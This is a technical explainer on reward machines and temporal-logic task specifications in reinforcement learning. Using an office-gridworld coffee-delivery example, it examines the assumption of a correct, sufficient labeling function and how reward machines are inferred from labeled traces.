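# Ground-truth labeling functions in reward machines and temporal-logic tasks

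## Reward machines, temporal logic and the step from states to propositions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible by acting and observing the results. In many tasks, the reward depends on the order of events. For example, a delivery robot should earn a reward at the office only if it has already picked up the coffee. Reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) are two notations for such tasks. Both describe a task using propositions, which are statements about the environment that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" or "the agent is in the office". A labeling function determines which propositions are true from what has just happened in the environment. The ground-truth labeling function is the one that is correct by definition of the task. Most methods in this field assume access to it, including those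 that infer a reward machine from experience.

### A reward that depends on the past

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward may depend on the current state and action, but on nothing earlier.

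The standard example in this literature, the office gridworld, breaks that restriction. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses it throughout, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with exact coordinates. In that version, the grid is 12 by 9 squares, the state is the agent's position, and the actions are up, down, left and right. One square holds a coffee machine, one is the office, others hold mail or carry the letters A to D, and a few hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office. Completing it earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

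Suppose the agent steps down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). The reward should be 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise. But s, a and s′ are the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can return both values. The right action can also depend on this history. An agent that starts at (4, 6), next to the coffee machine at (3, 6), should go left, return to (4, 6), and then go down, but a policy that depends only on position cannot specify different behavior for the two visits to (4, 6).

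In this task, the only memory the policy needs is whether the agent has the coffee yet. The policy could instead take the entire history of states and actions as input, perhaps through a recurrent neural network, but that history grows with every step and almost all of it is irrelevant.

### The reward machine

A reward machine stores that one fact. It is a finite-state machine that reads descriptions of what is happening and outputs rewards, and Toro Icarte and colleagues first proposed it in 2018. The descriptions come from a vocabulary P, a finite set of propositions. In the office it has eight members: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D, each true when the agent is at a square of that kind. A label is the set of propositions true at one step. With eight propositions there are 2⁸ = 256 conceivable labels, and 2^P is the usual notation for the set of all of them. The labeling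 function then has the form

L : S × A × S → 2^P

so it takes a transition (the state before, the action, the state after) and returns a label. For example, L((4, 6), left, (3, 6)) = {coffee}.

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one the machine starts in.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode.
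- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and a label and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

The coffee task needs two machine states and one terminal state. In u₀ the agent has no coffee. A label that contains "coffee" moves the machine to u₁, and any other label leaves it where it is. In u₁ the agent has coffee, and a label that contains "office" moves the machine to the terminal state, "done", with a reward of 1. All other transitions pay 0. (The version that Toro Icarte and colleagues draw has an extra rule: a label containing "decoration" ends the episode with no reward.)

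The table follows the episode that Parac and colleagues work through. By their convention the starting square gets a label too.

| Step | Action | Position after it | Label | Machine state, before → after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4, 6) | {} | u₀ → u₀ | – |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
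| 4 | down | (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → done | 1 |

The fourth column, read from top to bottom, is the trace of the episode: {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The position and label are the same at steps 0 and 2. Only the machine state differs, and the agent needs it to tell the two steps apart.

### The product of environment and machine

With the machine state written next to the position, the reward no longer depends on anything further back. Take any pair (s, u) and an action a. The environment draws the next state s′ from p(s′ | s, a), which depends on s and a alone. The labeling function turns (s, a, s′) into a label σ. The machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives δᵣ(u, σ). At no point does the calculation refer to an earlier step. The pairs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, the product of environment and machine, whose transition probabilities (for a machine that has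 not yet stopped) are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in this product as it does in the original environment with the machine attached. The office has 108 squares and the machine has three states, counting "done", so there are 324 pairs. Stepping down from (4, 5) now gives a reward of 1 in the pair ((4, 5), u₁) and 0 in the pair ((4, 5), u₀). A policy π(a | s, u) can go left from (4, 6) in u₀ and down in u₁.

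Standard algorithms run on the product unchanged. Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, needs only a larger table. An algorithm with access to the machine can also learn more from each step. Suppose the agent enters the office before it has any coffee and earns nothing. The label for that step is {office} whatever the machine state, so the algorithm can compute that the same step from u₁ would have led to "done" and a reward of 1, and learn from that imagined experience as well. Toro Icarte and colleagues generate one such experience per machine state after every action, and prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy.

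A reward machine has finite memory. It can distinguish histories that differ by a regular expression, so it can handle loops, sequences and conditions, but its rewards cannot depend on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a square. Whether it can express every Markovian reward function depends on the definition. In the general definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state outputs a whole reward function over (s, a, s′). That function can depend directly on the agent's position, so, as they state, a single-state machine can express any Markovian reward function. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, write that reward machines cannot represent even a Markovian task without a suitable labeling function. They mean the simple reward machine, which outputs a number based on the label and so cannot reward a particular square unless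 a proposition singles it out.

### The same task in temporal logic

LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a logic for statements about sequences. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), and two temporal operators. X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following one, and φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step until then. In practice, formulas mostly use two abbreviations, F φ ("eventually"), which stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always"), which stands for ¬F¬φ. We evaluate a formula over a trace, which is a sequence of labels. A proposition such as "coffee" is true at a step if that step's label contains it.

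The coffee task is

F (coffee ∧ F office)

which reads: at some step the agent is at the coffee machine, and from then on it eventually reaches the office. (Strictly, the formula would also accept a single step at which both propositions were true. No square in the grid is both.)

The rule about decorations takes more care. The natural move is to append "∧ G ¬decoration", but then no finite episode can complete the task, since the agent might always break something later. A formula whose truth a finite number of steps can settle is

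¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)).

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern for an agent that must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door, in that order, without touching lava.

A formula on its own is a test that a trace passes or fails. To train an agent on it, a program has to track how much of the formula the agent has satisfied so far, and there are two established ways to do this. Both matter most for LTL-conditioned policies, which take the formula as an input so that one trained agent can carry out many tasks, including tasks not seen in training.

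### Rewriting the formula

In *LTL2Action* (2021), Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues use an older procedure known as progression. After each step it replaces the formula with another that expresses what remains to be done. Write prog(σ, φ) for the result of progressing φ through the label σ. A proposition becomes "true" if σ contains it and "false" if not. Negation and conjunction pass the operation on to their parts, and X φ becomes φ. The rule for "until" is

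prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

where ∨ means "or". In words: either ψ comes out satisfied now, or φ holds now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. For "eventually" this reduces to prog(σ, F ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ F ψ.

These rules can be run by hand on the episode in the table. The first label is empty, so "coffee" becomes false, the conjunction inside the formula becomes false, and F (coffee ∧ F office) is left as it was. The second label is {coffee}. Now "coffee" becomes true and F office stays F office, which gives

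F office ∨ F (coffee ∧ F office).

The second half implies the first, so the formula simplifies to F office. LTL2Action uses a software library to simplify the formula after every step. Two empty labels then leave it unchanged. The last label, {office}, turns F office into "true", and the agent receives a reward of 1. If the formula had progressed to "false", as the version with decorations would if the agent broke a vase, the agent would have received −1.

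The formula here takes three forms, which correspond one-to-one to u₀, u₁ and "done". It serves as the machine state, and the same argument about pairs applies. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that sees only the current state and the current formula earns as much as an optimal policy that sees the whole history. Their agent therefore receives an observation and the progressed formula, which a neural network encodes. One of their comparisons measures the effect of rewriting the formula on tasks in which the agent must visit letters on a grid in order and avoid certain others. With the same type of recurrent encoder, agents averaged a total reward of 0.89 when the formula progressed and 0.32 when it stayed fixed and the network had to remember what the agent had already done.

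Progression works poorly for tasks that never end. The formula G F coffee ("visit the coffee machine again and again forever") progresses to itself at every step, whatever the agent does. It never becomes "true", so the agent never gets a reward.

### Running an automaton

The other method translates the formula into an automaton and tracks the automaton's state. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, finite-state machines that accept an infinite sequence of labels if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. These automata can handle endless tasks because the agent can collect a reward at each visit to an accepting state. For the coffee formula, the automaton is the same as the reward machine, with "done" as an accepting state that loops to itself. The theory uses the product of the environment and the automaton, but the program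 never builds it. The program stores only the current automaton state q and updates it with each new label.

An automaton state is only an index number, so the policy needs a description of what the state means. DeepLTL describes each state by the paths that lead from it to acceptance, and each path by a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. From u₀ in the version with decorations, the sequence is to reach a label with "coffee" and then a label with "office", avoiding any label with "decoration" in both steps. On five complex formulas in the letter grid, DeepLTL completed between 97% and 100% of episodes, compared with 41% to 79% for LTL2Action.

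However, DeepLTL must construct the full automaton and list its paths before the agent can act. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. It describes each automaton state by the progressed formula, plus a second formula that handles recurring obligations, so the program can build states one at a time as the agent reaches them. On a family of letter-grid tasks whose automata averaged 1,072 states, the agent built about seven states per episode and succeeded 91% of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL produced no action within ten minutes.

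### Labels as the only measure of progress

These systems differ considerably in what they store and how they present it to the policy, but they all use nearly the same update to record progress.

| Record of progress | Update after a step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine state u | u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) | Toro Icarte and colleagues |
| Formula φ | φ′ = prog(L(s, a), φ) | Vaezipoor and colleagues |
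| Automaton state q | q′ = δ(q, L(s)) | Jackermeier and Abate |

Authors define L over different arguments, and this affects timing, since a function of (s, a, s′) can register the agent's arrival in the office at once, while a function of the state it is leaving registers it a step later. In every row, though, the specification gets information about the environment only through L. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, calls labels "the only channel" by which a specification can refer to events inside the MDP. The same is true of formulas that don't affect the reward, such as those a monitor checks while the agent acts, because they too must be evaluated against the trace one step at a time.

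The policy still reads the state because it needs the agent's position to steer, but the position doesn't show whether the agent has the coffee, so the policy relies on u, φ or q for that. A general reward machine may compute the size of a reward from (s, a, s′), but it changes its machine state on labels alone. Büchi automata for some endless tasks contain jumps that consume no label. DeepLTL lets the policy choose when to take these jumps, and the automaton returns to checking labels afterward.

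The one real exception is Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machine, which has no labeling function. Its transitions have arithmetic conditions on the state, so moving from u₀ to u₁ would require x = 3 and y = 6 where the ordinary machine requires "coffee". These conditions serve the same purpose as propositions, and someone must still supply them, or at least supply templates for an algorithm to fill in.

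An ordinary reward machine depends completely on L. If the coffee machine is moved to the far corner of the grid, neither the reward machine nor the formula needs to change, as long as L returns {coffee} at the new square. If the grid stays the same but L returns {} at (3, 6), an agent that walks the route in the table will arrive at the office with the reward machine still in u₀, the formula still F (coffee ∧ F office), and a reward of 0.

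## What it means for a labeling function to be given and exact

Methods that infer reward machines usually assume that such errors don't occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that all the methods known when they wrote "assume access to a correct labelling function". Parac and colleagues describe the assumed function as an oracle that detects every event perfectly. Both descriptions combine several conditions, and a labeling function can meet some without meeting all. Authors also differ on what kind of function L is.

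### One symbol per state, a set per state, a set per transition

The simplest type of labeling function returns exactly one proposition for each state, L : S → P. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses it for an agent that patrols four rooms, A to D, in a 4 by 4 grid. Each square's label is the room it belongs to, so an agent that crosses three squares of room A, then one of B and one of C, produces the trace A, A, A, B, C. Because each state gets exactly one proposition, a square with nothing of interest needs its own proposition ("nothing here"), and so does every combination of properties that can occur together.

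The next type of labeling function maps each state to a set of propositions, L : S → 2^P. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses this definition and adds that there should be far fewer possible labels than states. The office grid doesn't meet this condition, since it has 256 possible labels for 108 squares, but only nine labels occur there: the empty set and one single-proposition set for each proposition.

The labeling function in the office example has type L : S × A × S → 2^P, so it returns a set of propositions for each transition. Some propositions require this type because they depend on more than the current state. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses an environment called the cookie domain, in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. One proposition is true if the agent pressed the button with its last action, which the agent's position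 alone can't determine. The agent sees only the room it is in, so the paper also replaces the states in the definition with observations, and the labeling function can't indicate that there is a cookie in another room.

These types are mostly interchangeable, because a set of propositions can serve as a single symbol in a larger alphabet, and a designer can store the last action in the state if a label depends on it. More importantly, all of them allow different situations to share a label, since L need not be one-to-one, as *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) points out. That makes a reward machine compact, but a label can leave out something the reward depends on.

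### Detectors, abstractions and reward functions

A labeling function returns the propositions that are actually true, whereas a detector, such as a camera with a classifier, estimates them. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) defines the environment to include both a ground-truth labeling function and an estimate of it, which contains every proposition the agent currently believes is at least 50% likely. In the paper's ten-square example, the agent fetches coffee, walks to the office without hitting an obstacle, and earns a reward of 1. The true trace is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, but sensor errors make the estimated trace {}, {coffee, obstacle}, {}, {office}, {office}. On the estimated trace, the correct reward machine registers a collision at the coffee machine and predicts a reward of 0.

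Other authors don't separate whether a labeling function is given from whether it is exact. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues ask for "a finite set of detectors" to serve as the vocabulary, which makes the detectors correct by definition.

A labeling function also resembles a state abstraction. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe abstraction as condensing a large problem to make it tractable while keeping the essential information. An agent can then act on the condensed states alone. With a labeling function, the policy still reads the full state, so the labels only have to preserve what the reward machine needs.

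A labeling function differs from a reward function because it returns no numbers. One labeling function can serve many tasks in the same building, such as fetching coffee, fetching mail, and patrolling A to D. Reward machines can also be reused across environments. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a reward machine "abstract" if its definition mentions only propositions and no states or actions. Such a machine works in any environment whose simulator supplies the labels.

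### Access, correctness, sufficiency and meaning

The assumption of a given and exact labeling function contains four conditions.

Access means the learner can find out the label at every step. Verginis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. The agent may have the whole map in advance and know which room contains the office, or it may have only accurate sensors that report the truth values as it moves around. Accurate sensors are enough for an algorithm that learns from its own episodes. Shehab and colleagues need more than either kind, because their method takes the complete labeled environment as input, including the transition probabilities.

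Correctness means that the learner receives the true label. Detector error rates and their effects on an inferred machine are a large, separate subject.

Sufficiency is a property of the vocabulary and is separate from labeling errors. A vocabulary is sufficient for a reward if any two histories with the same trace earn the same reward. Parac and colleagues state explicitly that traces must carry enough information to determine the reward and the end of the episode. More often, papers imply this condition by assuming that a suitable machine exists. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a machine as one that "encodes" a reward function if, for every trajectory, its outputs on the labels equal the rewards, and then assumes that exactly one machine does so. This requires a sufficient vocabulary and a task that needs only finite memory.

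For partially observable environments, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues set a higher standard, calling a reward machine perfect if the machine state, the current observation and the action predict the next observation and reward as accurately as the entire history would. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that whether a machine is perfect depends on the choice of labeling function.

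Meaning is the condition that a proposition's name fits the property it tracks, in new states as well as old ones. Renaming "coffee" to "p₁" throughout changes nothing in the traces or rewards except the name, but names matter to anyone who reads the machine or wants to use it in another building. One program might return {coffee} when the agent's coordinates are (3, 6), and another when a coffee machine stands on the agent's square. The two programs agree on every square of the original grid (they are coextensive there), so no trace, reward or policy from that grid can distinguish them, even though they disagree once someone moves the coffee machine.

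### Labels by stipulation and labels as a claim

When a designer writes both the labeling function and a simple reward machine, the first three conditions hold automatically. The program computes L at every step and gives the agent whatever reward the machine outputs for those labels. If L returns {coffee} at the tea machine, then tea counts as coffee in this task. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward can produce behavior its author never wanted, but the labels still can't be wrong as a description of the reward the agent actually receives. The only open question is whether the names fit the properties.

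The situation is different for someone who wants to explain an agent that already exists. Shehab and colleagues study this problem. Their method sees no rewards, only the behavior of an optimal agent and the labels, and infers a reward machine from them. They suggest that such methods could also reveal people's intentions. Their central equation is

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the machine state that the trace σ leads to.

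The left side of the equation is how often the agent takes action a in state s after the trace σ, which an observer can estimate. The right side is the policy that the agent is following. The equation holds only if the agent's memory of the past depends only on σ. This is true by construction for a simulated agent trained on a machine with these labels. For a person or an agent of unknown origin, it is an empirical claim about what the agent distinguishes. An observer could in principle test it by finding two histories with the same trace and final state, then checking whether the agent acts differently after them. If it does, the vocabulary is not sufficient for its behavior, even if the labels describe the building accurately.

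### One trace with two rewards

A small change to the office shows how a vocabulary can fail when every label is correct. Suppose the machine at (3, 6) serves regular coffee, and a new machine at (5, 6) serves decaf. Both squares have the label {coffee}, which is accurate, since decaf is coffee. But the people in the office pay only for regular. The agent starts at (4, 6), between the two machines. It can step left, come back and walk down to the office, or step right, come back and walk down. Both episodes produce the trace

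{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}

and the last reward is 1 in the first episode and 0 in the second.

No deterministic reward machine over this vocabulary fits both. The machine starts in u₀ each time and reads the same labels, so it is in the same machine state u when the agent enters the office. δᵣ(u, {office}) has a single value, so it can't be both 1 and 0. Adding machine states doesn't help, because the argument holds for any number of them. Letting the reward depend on the agent's current square doesn't help either, since the agent is in the office both times.

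*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) calls samples like this prefix-inconsistent. It deals with rewards that really are noisy, and its baseline algorithm collects each trace many times and averages the rewards before inferring a reward machine. Averaging would be misleading for the two coffee machines. If the agent had visited them equally often, the inferred reward machine would give a reward of 0.5 for any delivery, or less if the agent had mostly visited the decaf machine. Q-learning on pairs of position and reward-machine state would then assign the same value to stepping left and stepping right, because both routes pass through the same pair on the way back. The agent would therefore never learn to prefer regular coffee. Adding the proposition "regular" solves this problem.

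In this version the contradiction at least shows up in the data, but it may not if the two machines are at different distances from the start. Suppose the decaf machine is instead at (5, 8), three steps away, and the sample contains three episodes that each take the shortest route.

| Episode | Trace | Empty labels | Last reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, then office | {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} | 3 | 1 |
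| Decaf, then office | {}, {}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {}, {}, {office} | 7 | 0 |
| Straight to the office | {}, {}, {office} | 2 | 0 |

Now the traces differ, and a machine can fit them by counting steps. For example, it can give a reward only if the agent enters the office exactly three steps after a coffee label. That takes four machine states besides "done", where the original coffee task needed two. A smaller machine, with three machine states in a ring, also fits. Each empty label moves it one place around the ring, "coffee" leaves it where it is, and "office" gives a reward of 1 if the machine is back at its starting place. Three empty labels bring it back to the start, while seven and two do not. No machine with fewer states fits the three episodes, so an algorithm that searches for the smallest consistent machine could return this one, which predicts every reward in the sample even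 though "coffee" has no effect on it.

Both reward machines fail if the agent takes detours. Suppose it steps right and back before visiting the regular coffee machine, and does the same on its way to the office. The trace is then identical to the decaf trace in the table, but the reward is 1. The vocabulary was already insufficient, but this wasn't visible in the sample because the agent's habits made the number of steps match the kind of coffee.

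Shehab and colleagues offer a partial safeguard, an optional constraint under which a label that moves the machine into a state cannot also move it out again. Consecutive repeats of a label then have no further effect, so the machine cannot count them. Under this constraint, the first two traces in the table both reduce to {}, {coffee}, {}, {office}, which makes the contradiction immediately visible. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues use the same constraint when they compress traces by deleting consecutive repeats, which makes the search much faster. They warn that using it means assuming that repeats are uninformative. A task that required delivery within three steps could not be expressed.

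Without such a limit, a learner with an insufficient vocabulary tends to produce ever larger machines. Verginis and colleagues show that wrong labels can have the same effect. In their example, the sensors report an office on two adjacent squares, but only one of the offices is real. If the agent can stand still, for instance by walking into a wall, then waiting on the wrong square gives the same trace as stepping from it onto the right one. No machine fits, and they note that the search may build an arbitrarily large one, so they cap the number of machine states. A machine that keeps growing as episodes accumulate is therefore a reason to suspect the labels, although a complicated task would also make it grow for a while.

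### The division of labor between labels and machine

The proposition "regular" fixed the decaf example by moving a distinction into the labels. How much to put there is partly a matter of choice, and at one extreme the labels can encode the entire reward function. If a reward depends only on the current transition, and the vocabulary has a proposition for each reward value, such as "this transition has reward 1", then even a simple reward machine needs just one state. The machine is trivial because it only maps each label to the corresponding reward.

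The cookie domain comes close to this. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating a cookie, and the vocabulary includes "ate a cookie with the last action". A machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 whenever this proposition is true reproduces the reward exactly. But a single state can't store any memory, and an agent that can see only one room needs to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked. Toro Icarte and colleagues show three machines for this task, with one, three and four states, that all define the same reward. The three-state machine has enough memory for an optimal policy, and the four-state machine is perfect in the sense defined above. They therefore search for a machine that predicts the next label well, rather than the usual goal of the smallest machine that reproduces the reward.

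At the other extreme, a vocabulary can name every state separately. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), which treats the labeling function as unknown, observes that one can always choose as many propositions as there are states. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues use a similar vocabulary, with one proposition for every pair of action and observation, to prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many states of belief about its environment. So it is easy to find a vocabulary if sufficiency is the only requirement, but labels this specific do not generalize. In the office, each machine state would need a separate transition for each of 108 squares, and the machine would be useless in any other building.

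The table shows what different vocabularies do to the task of bringing regular coffee to the office.

| Vocabulary | Machine states needed, besides "done" |
|---|---|
| "coffee", "office" | no machine fits |
| "regular", "decaf", "office" | 2 |
| one proposition per square | 2 |
| "delivered regular coffee" | 1 |

The last row requires an environment whose state includes what the agent is carrying, because a labeling function over states or transitions has no memory and can't otherwise identify a coffee delivery. Information about the past must be stored in the state, the labels or the machine.

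"The simplest machine" has no meaning until someone fixes the vocabulary of propositions. Shehab and colleagues therefore define a minimal reward machine as one with the fewest machine states among those that explain the policy relative to a given labeled environment. Suppose one observer explains a robot with two machine states and another explains the same robot with one. The second explanation is not simpler if its single proposition represents a whole delivery. A fair comparison would either use the same vocabulary for both or also count the complexity of the propositions.

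### Symbolic reward machines

Krug and Neider designed symbolic reward machines to work without a labeling function. They object that environments in widely used collections return only a state and a reward, so a user who wants a reward machine must write a labeling function for each environment. That function has to be general enough for many tasks but specific enough for the task at hand. In a symbolic reward machine, the transitions instead carry formulas about the environment's state, and at every step exactly one of the formulas leading out of the current machine state must be true.

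The experiments cover three degrees of prior knowledge. In the first, the user supplies the entire machine, and the agent only learns a policy. In the second, the user supplies a list of formulas, and the algorithm arranges them into a machine. It starts with a single machine state and trains the agent until a reward contradicts the machine's prediction. It then stores that episode and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine consistent with all stored episodes. In the third, the user supplies only a template, which is either a box with a lower and an upper limit for each component of the state, or everything outside such a box. The solver fills in the limits.

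One test task is to visit three locations in an office grid in order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Another uses a modified Mountain Car, a standard control problem. The car has to climb the right-hand peak, return to the valley and nearly stop, and then climb the left-hand peak. In the discrete office, all three versions of the method reached the best possible score, while ordinary Q-learning, which has no memory, did badly. In the continuous environments, the symbolic methods scored well but fell short of the optimum, as did ordinary reward machines with neural networks. A network that received the last 100 states as input did worse than both.

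The algorithm found machines that were nearly right. In the discrete office with given formulas, its machine had one state fewer than the true one but agreed with it on every episode that can occur. With the box template, the learned formulas differed from the true ones but agreed with them at every whole-number position, so the two machines were equivalent on the grid. In the continuous office, the learned boxes were slightly off, and the rewards differed in slivers up to about 0.002 units wide around the edge of one target square. Krug and Neider attribute this to finite training.

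Whether the assumption has been removed depends on which of the four conditions is meant. Separate access to labels is no longer needed, because the formulas use only the state that the environment already returns. Errors can now enter only through the state. A faulty position sensor would make a formula about position evaluate incorrectly, just as a faulty coffee detector would make a label wrong.

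The theorems, however, still assume sufficiency. With given formulas, the algorithm converges to an equivalent machine if the agent sees every sequence of states infinitely often and the formulas "are sufficient to build an equivalent SRM". With templates, the templates must be able to express the formulas in the true machine. Krug and Neider point out that replacing each formula with a label, and adding a labeling function that returns the label when the formula is true, gives back the ordinary method. In their experiments, the two methods produced identical results from the same random seeds. So when the user supplies the machine, the formulas in it serve as the labeling function.

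The template version is a real advance because nobody has to specify beforehand which places matter. It would solve the decaf problem, since one box can contain (3, 6) and another the decaf machine. But the tests suit the template well, because the important places in the office are squares and the important conditions in Mountain Car are ranges of position and velocity. If regular coffee were available at ten scattered machines, the solver would need many boxes, and in these experiments the user chose the number of formulas per machine state. The boxes also have no names, and a box around (3, 6) will still match that square after someone moves the coffee machine. If the environment returned camera images instead of coordinates, limits on the brightness of individual pixels would not pick out "at the coffee machine" under changing light. Someone would first have to choose image features in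 which the relevant situations form boxes, and those features would have to meet the same sufficiency condition as a vocabulary.

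## How reward machines are inferred from labeled traces, and why the labels are assumed

If the labels are available, correct and sufficient, only the machine is unknown. The agent walks around the office and records a labeled trace and a sequence of rewards for each episode, and an algorithm looks for a machine that maps each trace to its rewards. Several families of algorithms do this in very different ways, but nearly all start from labels that someone else has supplied.

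### The smallest machine that fits the traces

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* states the task most plainly. A sample X is a finite set of pairs (λ, ρ), where λ is the trace of one episode and ρ lists the rewards, one per label. Write H(λ) for the rewards that a machine H outputs when it reads λ. The machine is consistent with the sample if

H(λ) = ρ for every (λ, ρ) in X,

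and the task is to find a consistent machine with as few machine states as possible.

Inferring a reward machine would be easy if the machine could have any number of states. An algorithm could create one state for every distinct prefix of a trace and connect the states in a tree. The tree would reproduce the sample but predict nothing about other episodes. A small machine can make predictions about new episodes because it has to treat many different histories alike.

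A reader can infer the reward machine by hand from the four episodes below. The agent starts each episode at (4, 6). The table leaves out the starting square's label so that each label has exactly one reward. In each episode, all rewards before the last one are 0.

| Episode | Route | Trace | Last reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee machine, then office | {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} | 1 |
| 2 | Office, one step back, office again | {}, {office}, {}, {office} | 0 |
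| 3 | Coffee machine twice, then office | {coffee}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} | 1 |
| 4 | Right to (5, 6), into the wall there, back, then office | {}, {}, {}, {}, {office} | 0 |

The tree for this sample has 17 machine states. One machine state is too few, because it would have a single reward for the label {office}, and the reward for {office} is 1 in episode 1 but 0 in episode 2.

A machine with two states, u₀ and u₁, and three labels has six transitions, each of which can lead to either state, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to connect it. If an empty label leaves the machine in u₀, then the machine is in u₀ when the agent first enters the office in episode 2. This means {office} gives a reward of 0 in u₀, so it must give a reward of 1 in u₁. The machine must therefore be in u₁ when the agent reaches the office in episode 1, which requires {coffee} to move it from u₀ to u₁ and empty labels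 to leave it there. Episode 3 shows that a second {coffee} must also leave it in u₁, and the second half of episode 2 shows that {office} must not move it out of u₀. These transitions form the familiar coffee machine.

If an empty label moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, similar reasoning leads to a different machine. Empty labels switch it between the two states, {coffee} always puts it in u₀, and {office} gives a reward of 1 in u₀ and 0 in u₁. In effect, it checks whether the number of empty labels since the last event is even. It fits episodes 1 to 3, but episode 4 rules it out because four empty labels return it to u₀, so it wrongly predicts a reward of 1.

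The difference between the two machines showed only because the agent hit a wall and stayed in place for a step. The squares of the grid alternate in color like a chessboard, so every move to another square changes the color. The office has the same color as the starting square and the opposite color to the coffee machine. An agent that never stood still and never visited another marked square would therefore produce no episode on which the two machines disagree. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* allows for such cases by limiting its guarantee of agreement to attainable traces, meaning those the environment can produce. In its experiment with a simulated car, the inferred machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every attainable trace.

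### Satisfiability solving with counterexamples

Checking 64 combinations is easy, but the number grows very quickly with more machine states and labels. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete, which follows from a 1978 result by E. Mark Gold, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. The JIRP algorithm, from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a logical formula true. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, JIRP writes a formula that has a solution exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists, and it builds the machine from the first solution found. On the four episodes above, the solver would find no solution at k = 1 and would find one at k = 2.

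The agent can start training before it has a complete sample. As in Krug and Neider's algorithm, it trains with the current machine until an episode's rewards differ from the machine's outputs. JIRP then adds this counterexample to the sample and infers a new smallest machine. Episode 4 would be a counterexample for an agent using the machine that counts empty labels.

The labeling function is used both to record the traces and to track the current machine state while the agent acts. The solver's input does not include which square the agent is on or which action it takes. For the car, the designers defined three propositions by hand. "Stopped at an intersection", for example, is true if the action was to stay in place and the car's location is on a fixed list of intersection entrances. They also assumed that the car always senses correctly whether it is on a road with priority.

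JIRP comes with a strong guarantee. It converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that episodes may last at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For an office with 108 squares and a machine with three states, this is 2¹¹¹ − 1, or about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps.

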